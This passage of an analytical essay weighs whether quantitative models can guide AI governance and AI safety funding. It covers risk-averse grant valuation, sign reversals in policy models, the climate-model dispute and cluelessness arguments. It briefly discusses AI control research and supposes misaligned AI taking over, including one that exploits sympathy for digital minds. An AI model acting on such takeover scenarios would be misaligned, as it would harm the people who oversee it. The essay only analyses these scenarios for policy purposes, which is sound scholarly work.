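With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary expected value. A donor can choose *k* by deciding what chance of saving 1,000 people she would need before preferring it to saving 10 people for certain. A risk-neutral donor would say 1 percent.

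| Chance of saving 1,000 that the donor requires | Weighted benefit | Weighted harm | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.90 | 2.43 | 16.47 |
| 3% | 5.45 | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| 5% | 2.24 | 3.73 | −1.49 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.84 | −4.48 |

The project's value turns negative when the donor requires a chance of about 4 percent. Most of the fall comes from the benefit, which loses most of its weight because it is unlikely. Without any chance of harm, the project's value would stay positive at every level of risk aversion. The 97.3 percent chance of no effect could not change the sign of the expected value, but it helps determine the sign once the donor is risk-averse. If the project were certain to have an effect, with the odds of good versus bad unchanged, its value to a donor who required 5 percent would be +451.

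This example counts any reduction in risk as a benefit. If only an averted catastrophe counts, success is rarer and the grant's estimated value changes sign sooner. Rethink Priorities found that a donor who required at least a 3 percent chance of success, defined this way, would reject every existential-risk project it modelled. Its analysis treats 5 percent as moderate risk aversion, based on the author's intuition and a Twitter poll.

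The next table gives some of the published scores for generic existential-risk projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, not for the AI template. The "risky" project has a higher expected value than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have an impact and more likely to backfire. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. Units can differ between rows.

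| How the donor treats risk | Risky project | Conservative project | Malaria charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extra weight on the project's worst-ranked results | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| Extra weight on results in proportion to how bad they are | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Values any reduction in risk, with mild aversion to ambiguity | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Values any reduction in risk, with strong aversion to ambiguity | −5 | 4 | 1 |
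| Extra weight on the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Extra weight on the worst states, with strong aversion to ambiguity | −4 | 3 | 1 |

Donors who fear the worst states of the world may still support the risky project, because extinction is one of those states, but donors who fear wasting money or doing harm reject it. The conservative project has a positive value in five of the seven rows, so a cautious donor can still fund work on existential risk if she can find projects that are unlikely to backfire. For the AI template itself, one early run gave an expected value of 154 DALYs per $1,000, and the risk-averse rules gave values from −56 to 154.

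In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations among causes, including AI safety, using a newer model with eight ways of treating risk. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, one of them discounts the best 2.5 percent of outcomes and counts the rest in full. The organisation calls this threshold a judgement call. With the old AI template's settings, successes make up only 1.89 percent of outcomes, so this rule would discount all of the benefit and none of the harm. Ignoring the best 2.5 percent entirely would give the project a value of −2.4, while ignoring only the best 1 percent would give it a value of +6.5.

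### Where the 70 percent comes from

Including a backfire probability lets the grant model produce a negative answer, which Jones's model of safety spending never can. It also gives critics a figure to dispute, and Rethink Priorities defends explicit models mainly by arguing that they make such assumptions visible. But the figure needs justification because it is an input to the grant model, whereas in the licensing example the chance that the policy helps was calculated from assumptions about the rival and the leader.

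The model's designers had hoped to base the defaults on evidence and expert opinion, but they could not agree on the values and advised users to put very little trust in them. Past grants cannot be used to estimate the figure, because nobody can observe whether a grant raised or lowered the chance of extinction. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could justify a precise number here.

A funder could at least try to work out the chance of harm from the ways a project might cause it. Suppose a research project would make AI systems easier to control, which would lower risk by 7 units. This would also make the systems easier to sell, so companies would deploy them sooner, raising risk by anything from 0 to 10 units, with every value equally likely. The project would then have a 70 percent chance of lowering risk overall.

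Now suppose the funder finds a team whose research is twice as effective. If the harm stays the same, the project lowers risk by 14 units and raises it by at most 10, so it is certain to help. But if better control also doubles the effect on deployment, the harm ranges from 0 to 20 units and the chance of doing good is still 70 percent. The grant model cannot distinguish these cases, because it gives each simulated project either a good effect or a bad one, but never both.

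Separate projects can also backfire for the same reason. Suppose each of ten grants has a 30 percent chance of doing harm and otherwise does good. If the chances are independent, the chance that more than half of the grants do harm is only 5 percent. If all ten depend on a single question, such as whether safety research speeds up the race, it is 30 percent. The philosopher Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, shows that aversion to risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to divide money among charities. Dividing money protects a funder much less when the charities' failures have a common cause. Rethink Priorities adds that one bad policy project could damage the prospects of others, and thinks this problem may matter most for AI grants.

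The amount of money may also change the odds that a project succeeds or backfires. The 2026 model assumes that each fund becomes less effective as it receives more, until further money achieves nothing. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this treats a falling chance of success the same way as a rising chance of backfiring. If a fund starts with a positive score, further money can therefore become useless in the model, but not harmful.

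### Declining to fund

A funder who is unsure whether an AI project would help can spend the money on something else. The malaria charity has a positive score in every row of the table, and a less risky AI project might do almost as much good as the one she rejects. Many people also think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, which is a reason to require more than a slightly positive expected value.

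However, declining to fund leaves the original danger in place. Rethink Priorities points out that ignoring a small probability of existential catastrophe is risky for anyone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes. Difference-making risk aversion does not capture this risk because it measures every result against what would happen if the donor did nothing, so doing nothing always scores zero.

The rule can give contradictory advice depending on which option is treated as the baseline. A donor who requires a 5 percent chance in the example above gives the AI project a value of −1.5 and declines to start it. Now suppose the project is already under way and she is considering cancelling it. Cancelling has a 1.89 percent chance of losing a benefit of 1,000 and a 0.81 percent chance of avoiding a harm of 300. By the same formula, cancelling is worth about −29, so she should let the project continue.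 Her decision therefore depends on whether the project has already started, although the possible consequences for the world are the same. This is a serious objection to using the rule alone, especially for a government that must choose between two courses of action and cannot treat either as neutral.

*How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* describes a compromise in which the organization plans to keep calculating expected value but also use risk-averse theories, partly to find options that do well under all of them. When no such option exists, a funder can still investigate a project before paying for it. With the template's settings, learning in advance whether an effect would be good or bad would raise the project's expected value by 15 percent, because the funder could decline the project if it would do harm. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the gain would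 be 75 percent. Delaying a project to investigate it is worthwhile only if the delay loses less value than this and the investigation can reveal whether the project would help or harm.

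## What the reversals have in common and whether such models should guide policy

People can find out whether a policy helps only if the answer depends on something they can observe. The table lists one policy from each kind of model discussed so far and the point at which its effect changes sign.

| Policy | What changes the sign | Break-even value | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
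| Licence for the leading developer (invented example) | A careless rival overtakes the leader | A 36% chance that the rival is ahead | Partly, from how rivals respond to similar rules |
| Using a risky AI that speeds up growth (Jones) | The annual risk of extinction, or the value of a year of life | A risk of 1.67% a year | Perhaps for the risk, but not for how much risk is acceptable |
| Pause during rapid progress (Gan) | The pause starts late, or safety research achieves little | About month 16 of 18; for a pause at the start, 2% of the assumed research productivity | Partly, by measuring what safety research achieves |
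| Minimum safety standard for the specialist (Laufer and colleagues) | The developer stops investing in safety | Harmful between 1.5 and 2, where unregulated safety is 2 | Yes, by comparing products before and after a rule |
| Better safeguards for competing developers (Fudenberg and Koh) | Developers who were holding back start to race | A hazard of 0.5 in the example | Partly, since outsiders can observe restraint but not the hazard |
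| Large AI safety grant (Rethink Priorities) | The project backfires too often or too badly | A 23% chance that an effect is good, if harms are 0.3 times as large as benefits | No, because nobody can observe a grant's effect on extinction risk |

### Where the reversals come from

Each of these policies has at least two opposing effects, and the modeller subtracts one from the other. When the two are close in size, a small error in either estimate can reverse the result. If a policy is estimated to remove 10 points of risk and add 9, the net benefit is 1 point, and the policy does harm if it actually adds more than 10, about 11% above the estimate. If the estimated addition is only 2 points, the true figure would have to be more than five times the estimate for the policy to do harm. A late pause in Gan's scenario resembles the first case, and a pause at the start has a far wider margin for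 error than the second.

In the licence, safety standard and safeguards examples, the harm comes from how another company responds, and that response can be sudden. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer keeps its whole safety budget when the specialist faces a floor of 1.4 but drops all of it when the floor is 1.6. A government that tried a mild rule and saw no reaction would therefore learn little about a slightly stricter one. A government can sometimes change the response, though, for instance by setting a floor for the developer too.

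Some reversals depend on a setting that the government controls. In the influence diagram, a half-strict licence lowered the risk while a fully strict one left it unchanged, and Gan's pause helps if it starts before about month 16. The government can avoid these reversals by choosing a better setting if it knows roughly where the threshold is. This would be difficult for a pause, because month 16 is two months before the end of the takeoff, and nobody living through a takeoff would know when it would end.

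Reversals that come from value assumptions need not involve a mistake. Twenty years of AI use raises expected welfare under one of Jones's assumptions about risk aversion and lowers it under another, although the danger is the same in both cases. A donor's dislike of wasting money can likewise make the value of a safety grant negative. More research on AI would not settle these differences, so a modeller should report the result for each set of values separately.

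### How wrong an estimate has to be

The margin of error before a conclusion reverses varies widely. A pause at the start of Gan's takeoff still helps if safety research is nearly 50 times less productive than Gan assumes. The safety grant keeps a positive expected value until its harms are almost eight times as large as in the template. If the best estimate of the rival's chance under licensing is 20 percent, the licence does harm once the true figure is 1.8 times as high. In Jones's model, an AI with an estimated annual risk of 1 percent stops being worth using if the true risk is 1.7 times as high. The safety standard has the narrowest margin. A floor of 2.2 helps when customers pay 4 for each unit of safety, but does harm if they pay slightly more than 4.4.

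These factors mean little without some idea of how uncertain each number is. A regulator might be able to estimate what customers pay for safety to within 10 percent, so the narrowest margin may not be the most worrying. Jones considers annual risks of 1 and 2 percent both plausible, so a factor of 1.7 is well within his uncertainty.

A missing pathway can also reverse a model's conclusion, even when one number could be far off without doing so. The factor of 50 for an early pause comes from a scenario with no rival that could take the lead, and adding a more dangerous rival can make the same pause harmful.

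### The dispute in climate economics

Economists have argued for more than a decade over whether models with such uncertain inputs should guide climate policy. The dispute concerns *integrated assessment models*, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Governments use them to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does. Regulators can count that amount as a benefit for each ton of emissions a rule prevents.

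Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, is the best-known critic of the models. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, concluded that this judgment was too generous, because the models also make people think they know more than they do.

One of Pindyck's complaints is that modellers can choose important inputs freely. William Nordhaus, who developed the DICE model, estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton in 2011. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review implied more than $200, mainly because it used a much lower discount rate. Pindyck concludes that the model is almost a distraction, since anyone who has chosen a discount rate already has a rough answer.

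He has a further objection to the *damage function*, which converts warming into lost GDP. DICE multiplies GDP by:

1 ÷ (1 + π₁*T* + π₂*T*²)

Here *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius, and π₁ and π₂ are parameters that the modeller chooses. Pindyck points out that neither theory nor data gives a reason to prefer a square over, say, a cube. If the π₁ term is left out and both versions give a loss of 3 percent of GDP at 3 degrees, then at 6 degrees the version with a square gives a loss of 11 percent and the version with a cube gives 20 percent. There is little evidence for choosing between them because, as Nordhaus (2017) acknowledges in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, studies of damage generally stop at about 3 degrees.

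Many modellers handle such doubts by giving the parameters probability distributions and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing if the distributions and the equation are both arbitrary. In earlier work he compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they gave very different estimates of how much society should pay to prevent it.

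This criticism applies at least as strongly to AI. In Gan's model, an assumed functional form determines whether the compute that builds up during a pause helps or harms, and running the model more times cannot show which form is right. Climate modellers can at least use physics to link emissions to temperature, but AI modellers have no comparable science for most of the links between a policy and a catastrophe.

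Pindyck would replace the large models with a short calculation based on expert opinion. In his illustration, experts think that in 50 years climate change might cut GDP by 10 percent (with probability 0.2), 30 percent (0.1) or 50 percent (0.05), for an expected loss of 7.5 percent. Dividing the present value of preventing that loss by the cut in emissions needed to prevent it gives a cost per ton. He accepts that this is also a model, but thinks people would find it easier to understand. He does not consider the weakness of the large models a reason for inaction, because he thinks the chance of catastrophe should be the main argument for strict limits on emissions. Resources for the Future's *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* says that opponents of climate policy have misinterpreted his conclusions.

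His method would be harder to use for AI. He asks experts how large a cut in emissions would prevent a catastrophe, which assumes that cuts help. Experts asked about a pause or a licence would first have to judge whether it helps at all. If they gave only a final probability, nobody could see whether they had considered how rivals would respond.

### Replies to Pindyck

In *Integrated assessment of climate change*, Weyant (2014) takes the empirical criticisms seriously but thinks Pindyck misunderstands what the models are for. People cannot solve many interacting equations in their heads, and a model lets them work out what would follow from a given assumption. The uncertainty comes from the climate problem itself and would remain without the models. Weyant thinks the models' most important contribution may be to identify the critical issues, such as discounting and damage. He calls their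 numbers a good place to start thinking about policy but "a poor place to finish".

Nordhaus's results support both sides. He estimates the social cost of carbon in 2020 at $22 a ton with a discount rate of 5 percent and $133 with a rate of 2.5 percent. When he allowed for uncertainty in five other inputs, including the damage function, the average estimate rose by only about 15 percent. He also reviewed 25 years of changes to DICE and found that the social cost of carbon was among the results he had revised most sharply. These figures are a good reason to distrust any single estimate. But economists learned how much the discount rate matters partly by running such models, so Pindyck relies on them when he argues that the choice of rate almost settles the answer.

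In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) base their case for using these models on what government needs. US agencies must compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and an agency that leaves out climate damage in effect values it at zero. In 2008, a federal appeals court sent a fuel-economy rule back to regulators partly for this reason, holding that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero". Metcalf and Stock also doubt that an expert panel could do better without the models. Many of the experts have spent their careers building them, and governments usually choose panels to represent a range of views, which invites political influence.

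This defence depends on knowing the sign of the effect. All these economists agree that another ton of carbon dioxide does harm, so even a rough positive estimate is probably better than zero. Weyant relies on the same agreement when he says imperfect numbers still move policy "in the right direction". But for a licence's effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe, zero may be in the middle of the plausible range, so a rough estimate may have the wrong sign.

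Climate policy also provides little evidence of how well governments make decisions that depend on a model. As of 2015, Metcalf and Stock knew of no major US regulation for which the social cost of carbon had been decisive. The Clean Power Plan, a proposal to limit emissions from power stations, would have passed a cost-benefit test even with climate damage valued at zero, because it also reduced harmful particulates.

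### The modelling manifesto and criticism of AI models

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) wrote a broader critique, the manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, while politicians were presenting their COVID-19 policies as the dictates of science. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about the purposes and values behind a model, consider what effect its numbers will have, and admit what they do not know.

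They give the example of a forecast that 510,000 people in the United Kingdom would die if nobody acted against the virus. The figure looks accurate to two digits, but when the forecasters varied just one parameter, their estimates ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. Gan's estimate of a 64.5 percent risk under a cap on hazard could mislead people in the same way, because the cap can raise the risk if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumed.

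The warning about complexity is a problem for anyone who wants modellers to include more pathways. The US Department of Energy assessed a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain using a model with 286 sub-models, which had to predict whether the site would stay safe for a million years. But the time water would take to seep down to the waste, a crucial quantity, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty made the size of the model irrelevant.

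A model of AI licensing that includes a dozen responses by companies and states could easily end up the same way. One solution is to add only pathways that could change the sign of the result. If a licence lowers risk by 4.4 points, the modeller can leave out a harm of at most half a point, unless there are many such harms.

Critics of AI risk assessment have reached similar conclusions. Paz argues that finer risk categories and better metrics cannot fix a method that treats risk as a fixed property of an AI system, because companies adapt to the rules. But Paz still recommends simulating a law before adopting it, to discover unwelcome responses rather than to predict the outcome.

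Kolt and colleagues use FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, to show how hard AI is to forecast. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would stay too hard for AI for at least several years, but OpenAI's o3 model solved over a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved only 2 percent. Tao's forecast was an expert's judgement, so the example counts against relying on experts as much as on models.

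Kolt and colleagues support early action by comparing AI rules with border closures in a pandemic, which do the most good when people know least about the disease. This is a fair objection to waiting for a reliable model, but the comparison works best for policies that are known to help. Closing a border early slows the spread of a disease, but an early licence might put a careless developer ahead.

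### Choosing a policy or clarifying a disagreement

Several critics would keep climate models but restrict their use. In *Model confirmation in climate economics*, Millner and McDermott (2016) value them for qualitative insight into how results depend on ethical and empirical assumptions, but worry that governments increasingly use them to make quantitative choices. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts them as guides to research but not to policy decisions.

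Defenders of such models usually answer that people who reject them still make assumptions. A government that adopts a licence to reduce the risk of catastrophe is assuming that the rival's chance of being ahead will stay below some level, whether or not anyone has calculated it. In the influence diagram, that level is about 36 percent. Officials who had been arguing about competition in general could then look for evidence on whether the rival's chance is above or below it.

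This is a good reason to build the model, but not a sufficient reason for the government to adopt whichever policy it ranks first. The ranking also depends on an estimate of the rival's chance, which may come from the officials' own judgement. If all plausible estimates give the same sign, the model's arithmetic is enough. Otherwise the ranking depends on which estimate the officials use, and if they supplied that estimate themselves, they are still relying on the judgement they wanted the model to improve.

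A defender could reply that governments have to choose anyway, and that a weak guide is better than none. Suppose a policy is equally likely to lower risk by 5 points or raise it by 5, and a model identifies the direction correctly 60 percent of the time. A government that adopts the policy only when the model's result is favourable lowers risk by half a point on average. If the possible harm were 10 points, the model would have to be right more than two thirds of the time for this approach to be better than doing nothing.

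The reply is sound if the model is that reliable, but nobody can tell whether an AI governance model is, because such models, unlike weather models, have no record of tested forecasts. Even a high success rate would not be enough. The licensing diagram without an arrow to the race gives a favourable result for every licence that makes the leader safer. It would be right whenever such a licence helped, but a government that followed it would do no better than one that adopted all such licences without a model. Before relying on a favourable result, a government should check that plausible inputs could have produced an unfavourable one.

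Models can also make a decision worse by giving a guess more authority. Pindyck cites the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. He thinks they were a few simple, mistaken ideas with numbers attached, and that people trusted them partly because they ran on a computer. Saltelli and colleagues add that politicians can avoid responsibility for a decision by attributing it to a model.

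A model can therefore reasonably guide a choice when its result on whether the policy helps or harms stays the same across the inputs and pathways that informed critics propose. Otherwise it is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. In Gan's scenario, low research productivity is a poor reason to reject an early pause, and the argument should be about rivals instead. Jones's model cannot settle whether to use an AI whose annual risk is either 1 or 2 percent, because the answer depends on the probability that the risk is 2 percent, which is no easier to estimate than the risk itself.

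### What a model report should disclose

Saltelli and colleagues want full disclosure of a model's assumptions and limits, and Metcalf and Stock want estimates that others can reproduce, review and regularly update. A report on a policy that might do harm should also state how easily the estimated effect could change sign.

Modellers should report the break-even value of every disputed number and state what they held fixed. If two numbers could easily be wrong together, they should also show the combinations at which the policy stops helping. This would make it harder to get a desired result by choosing convenient inputs, which Pindyck considers far too easy. A supporter of licensing might put the rival's chance at 20 percent and an opponent at 40 percent, but both would have to report the same break-even value of 36 percent, so readers could see which assumption produced each result.

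Modellers should also report the share of plausible cases in which the policy helps, the share in which it harms, and the average size of each effect. These shares depend on who decides what is plausible, so modellers should disclose who chose the input ranges and consult people who disagree about the policy.

Finally, the report should list the pathways the modeller knows about but left out, with the direction of each one's effect and how large that effect would have to be to change the sign of the result. It should also disclose any calibration that assumes the answer, such as Gan's choice of a research productivity value that makes an early pause work. The next table shows what these disclosures might contain for the licence.

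| Disclosure | Content for the licensing example |
|---|---|
| Break-even value | The licence does harm if the rival's chance of being ahead exceeds 36%, or 25% if the licence cuts the leader's risk only to 0.16 |
| Share of plausible cases | It helps in about half of cases and harms in about half; with a narrower range for the rival's chance, it helps in 87% |
| Omitted pathways | The rival might copy the leader's safety methods, which would favour the licence; the leader might move abroad, which would count against it |
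| Size needed to change the sign | With the wider range, an omitted harm of just over 0.2 points of risk |

The most important of these results should come before any average, because people tend to remember a single number. A US government working group published four estimates of the social cost of carbon, three for different discount rates and one for unusually severe damage. But when two senators proposed a carbon fee in 2014, they set it at $42 a ton, following the central estimate. If the modeled cases split evenly between an AI policy helping and harming, the summary should begin by saying that the model cannot determine whether the policy helps. Saltelli and colleagues commend the epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician, "there is no number-answer to your question".

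Break-even values could also help legislators decide when to revise a law. Kolt and colleagues observe that the main AI governance frameworks allow for changes but do not specify what information should prompt them. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a type of system to its high-risk list or removing one. A licensing law could require a review if foreign developers closed a specified share of their gap with the leader, set well short of the point where the licence would start to do harm.

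## Cluelessness and the pathways no model contains

A modeller can list only the omitted pathways she has thought of. Some philosophers think unforeseen effects matter so much that people are *clueless*, meaning they have no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better overall consequences. If these philosophers are right, the problem would remain even if every governance model disclosed its break-even values.

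### Symmetric and conflicting effects

The philosopher James Lenman made the modern case for cluelessness in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and supposes she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this. Most acts are like his to some extent, because anything that affects who has children, or when, changes who exists in every later generation. The foreseeable consequences of an act are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best total consequences, people have very little idea which acts are right.

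Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that people can ignore many of these effects when making decisions. Suppose a driver takes a different route to work. This slightly changes when other people get home, which may change which children they have, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But the usual route could also lead to a tyrant, and the driver has no reason to think either route more likely to do so. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. The unknown effects are symmetric, so they cancel out in expectation, and the driver can choose a route based on traffic.

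In *complex cluelessness*, people have specific reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better than those of another, specific reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, saving children from malaria changes the size of the next generation, which could help or harm later generations. The frontier AI licence is a similar case because it has opposite effects on the leader and the rival. Not knowing the size of either effect is no reason to treat them as equal.

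### A set of probabilities for the licence

Someone in this position may find that the evidence supports many probability distributions and gives her no reason to pick one. *Imprecise probabilities* represent her beliefs with the whole set. In the licensing example, suppose informed people could defend any value from 0.10 to 0.60 for *r*, the chance that the careless rival is ahead if the government requires a licence. The risk of catastrophe is 22 percent without the licence and 12 + 28*r* percent with it. The licence therefore lowers the risk by 7.2 percentage points if *r* is 0.10 and raises it by 6.8 if *r* is 0.60.

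With every value of *r* equally likely, the licence had a small expected advantage of 0.2 points. A government with imprecise probabilities has no such average, so it needs another way to choose. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen considers the *maximality rule*, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The licence has the higher expected value under some distributions and the lower under others, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Mogensen argues that beliefs about the far future should be so imprecise that people cannot say whether a donation to a leading malaria charity does good overall.

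Two options that the rule does not rank are *incomparable*, which is different from being equally good. If the licence were exactly as good as no licence, any small improvement would make it the better choice. But suppose the government improves the licence so that the risk is one point lower whatever *r* is. The licence's effect would then range from lowering the risk by 8.2 points to raising it by 5.8, and the rule would still not rank it above no licence.

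The rule can still rank some options. It ranks the improved licence above the original, even though their ranges of possible risk overlap almost completely (13.8 to 27.8 percent and 14.8 to 28.8 percent), because the improved licence's risk is one percentage point lower under every distribution. So a government that cannot tell whether to require a licence may still be able to tell which of two licences is better.

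### The argument from unawareness

The range for *r* reflects uncertainty about a pathway people have already identified. In a 2025 series of essays, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that *unawareness* is a deeper problem. People have not thought of some futures at all, and they conceive of others only coarsely. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers a vast number of possible worlds, some much worse than others because the AI systems in them would be more spiteful.

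His argument concerns *impartial altruists*, people who want to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, sets it out in three premises:

- To prefer one act on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
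- If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she cannot say which act her idealised self would favour.
- Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of real acts is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any act to any other, and should suspend judgement.

DiGiovanni replaces expected value with *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. A person starts with the hypotheses she is aware of and adds a catch-all for everything else. She divides these coarse hypotheses into more specific scenarios and gives each a value. For each strategy, she calculates an expected value under every probability distribution that she cannot exclude without being arbitrary. Each strategy therefore has a set of expected values, and she compares strategies using the maximality rule.

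His main example is research on *AI control*, which means methods for keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad. He divides the future into four possibilities: rogue AI colonises space, people with benevolent values do, people with malevolent values do, or something else happens. The effect of the research is then:

Effect = sum over the four futures of (change in probability × value of that future)

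DiGiovanni calls his inputs wild guesses. The best rogue-AI future he considers has a value of 1. Each row of the table shows two sets of inputs within his ranges.

| What differs between the two sets | Effect with the first set | Effect with the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future: 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Research makes a rogue-AI future 0.5 points less likely or 0.5 points more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
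| Research makes a benevolent human future 0.2 points more likely or only 0.04 points | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the second and third rows, the probability of "something else" changes too, so that the total stays the same.

The first row reflects doubt about whether the future that the research prevents is worse than the one that replaces it. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even value of a benevolent human future is 1.42, well inside DiGiovanni's range. He calls this a failure of *outcome robustness*. The other two rows show failures of *implementation robustness*, where the research does not change the probabilities as intended. The research might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from better projects.

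Even an intervention that mostly works as intended can do harm overall. Suppose it moves 10 percentage points of probability from a rogue-AI future to a benevolent human one, and 1 point from the rogue-AI future to a malevolent human one. It does more harm than good if the loss in going from the rogue-AI future to the malevolent one is more than ten times the gain in going from the rogue-AI future to the benevolent one. DiGiovanni gives a case of this kind to show that people can know which future is best and still not know whether their intervention helps.

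These are reversals like those in the governance models, and DiGiovanni chose each pair of inputs to produce a reversal. They show what follows if the ranges are as wide as he thinks. The case for suspending judgement depends on whether anyone could justify narrower ranges.

### Acting on a best guess

Intuition may take account of more than any explicit model. DiGiovanni thinks it deserves trust in everyday choices, where people understand the main mechanisms and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A sandwich could in principle kill someone through a mechanism she has never considered, but she can trust her intuition that it is safe because she understands eating fairly well and has eaten many sandwiches. Neither condition holds for the long-run effects of AI policy. Skilled forecasters have a record in geopolitics, but it is weak evidence that they could predict the course of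 a civilisation run by systems more intelligent than people.

DiGiovanni answers many published criticisms, including one he credits to Lewis, that intuitions about the overall good need only be slightly better than chance to justify a choice. He replies that intuitions may also reflect other things, such as which ideas people find interesting, and that it is unclear how to weigh this against the modest evidence in their favour. Lewis's point would be enough if people knew their intuitions were better than chance, but a government that thinks its intuition about licences is right between 45 and 60 percent of the time does not know whether that intuition is better than chance.

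Another critic, Ngo, observes that people never have a complete model, even of simple decisions, and asks why they are not clueless about those too. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree, and that options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This criterion is sensible, but it does not settle which decisions meet it. Hardly anyone would suspend judgement about a button certain to cause endless suffering for everyone and do nothing else. Real policies are far less clear than the button, but DiGiovanni still needs to show that all of them meet the criterion.

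Moffett similarly replies that justifying a belief does not require certainty, and that some kinds of act may keep their short-term advantage in the long run. He also argues that the later effects of catastrophic and non-catastrophic acts are not symmetrical. His reply is more convincing for a measure that clearly prevents a disaster than for a licence, because it depends on a known short-term advantage, which the licence may not have.

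Greaves and William MacAskill had already considered unawareness in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that failing to think of a possibility is like any other lack of information. It may lead to a mistaken expected value, but so may uncertainty about which of several familiar possibilities is true. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty a person can at least specify the outcomes she is weighing. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine their argument for work that benefits the far future. They think no reasonable set of probabilities would include one that implies efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire.

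They disagree about which distributions belong in the set. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), *AMA*, a public question session, a reader asks whether the set should contain every distribution the evidence allows, or only those there is a positive reason to take seriously. DiGiovanni accepts neither standard exactly. He suggests setting probabilities in the usual way and, when the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all.

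This method leaves a great deal to judgement. Two modellers applying it to the licence might arrive at ranges for *r* that end at 0.35 and 0.60. The first would rank the licence above no licence, and the second would suspend judgement. The edges of a range can be arbitrary, which is also DiGiovanni's objection to a single precise probability, and here an edge determines the answer. This doesn't justify returning to a precise probability, but it does mean that a person can be as unsure whether she is clueless as she is about the policy.

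### Whether unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill and Soares suggest that people should treat the effects they are unaware of as cancelling out, since nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new pathway would break this symmetry, because the discovery is also evidence about the pathways still undiscovered.

He gives the example of someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be able to suffer. She learns that her campaign could help a misaligned AI win people's sympathy and take over. Perhaps she should now expect more harms of this kind among the pathways she has not found. But people may also find alarming ideas more readily than reassuring ones, in which case she should expect fewer. She again faces complex cluelessness, because she has reasons in both directions and no way to weigh them.

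One reader objected that this is good news, because if the information shows which way an estimate is biased, people should correct the estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni replied that the information suggests several different corrections. The audit example partly supports him, since a modeller who had found only relocation would have had little basis for predicting that the next pathway, copying, would favour audits.

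But not knowing the direction of the next discovery is different from having strong conflicting evidence about it. If the modeller only has general worries about how people come up with hypotheses, treating the unknown pathways as roughly neutral seems reasonable, at least for small effects. DiGiovanni's reply is stronger where people have found large effects in both directions, as they have for most AI policies.

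### Past reversals

DiGiovanni also argues from history that if earlier altruists often discovered something that reversed their view of what was good, present altruists should expect to do the same. In a version of this worry that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the value of scientific progress.

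Ben West challenges this appeal in the question session by asking for a clear case in which people were confident that something did good, then learned of one new consideration and became confident that it did harm. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigns to get people to eat less beef. If people replace beef with meat from smaller animals, such as chickens, many more animals may suffer for the same amount of food. DiGiovanni guesses that many campaigners changed their minds when they realised this.

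West is not convinced, because he remembers the problem from one of the first conferences he attended and thinks he first read about it in a 2007 essay. He makes the same point about another of DiGiovanni's examples, early warnings about dangerous AI, which may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful the technology could be. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this kind of danger an "attention hazard" in 2011, and West recalls someone saying in 2015 that a well-known AI safety organisation did more harm than good for this reason. West argues that people had thought of the danger and may simply have misjudged its size. He adds that effective altruists in 2026 mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016.

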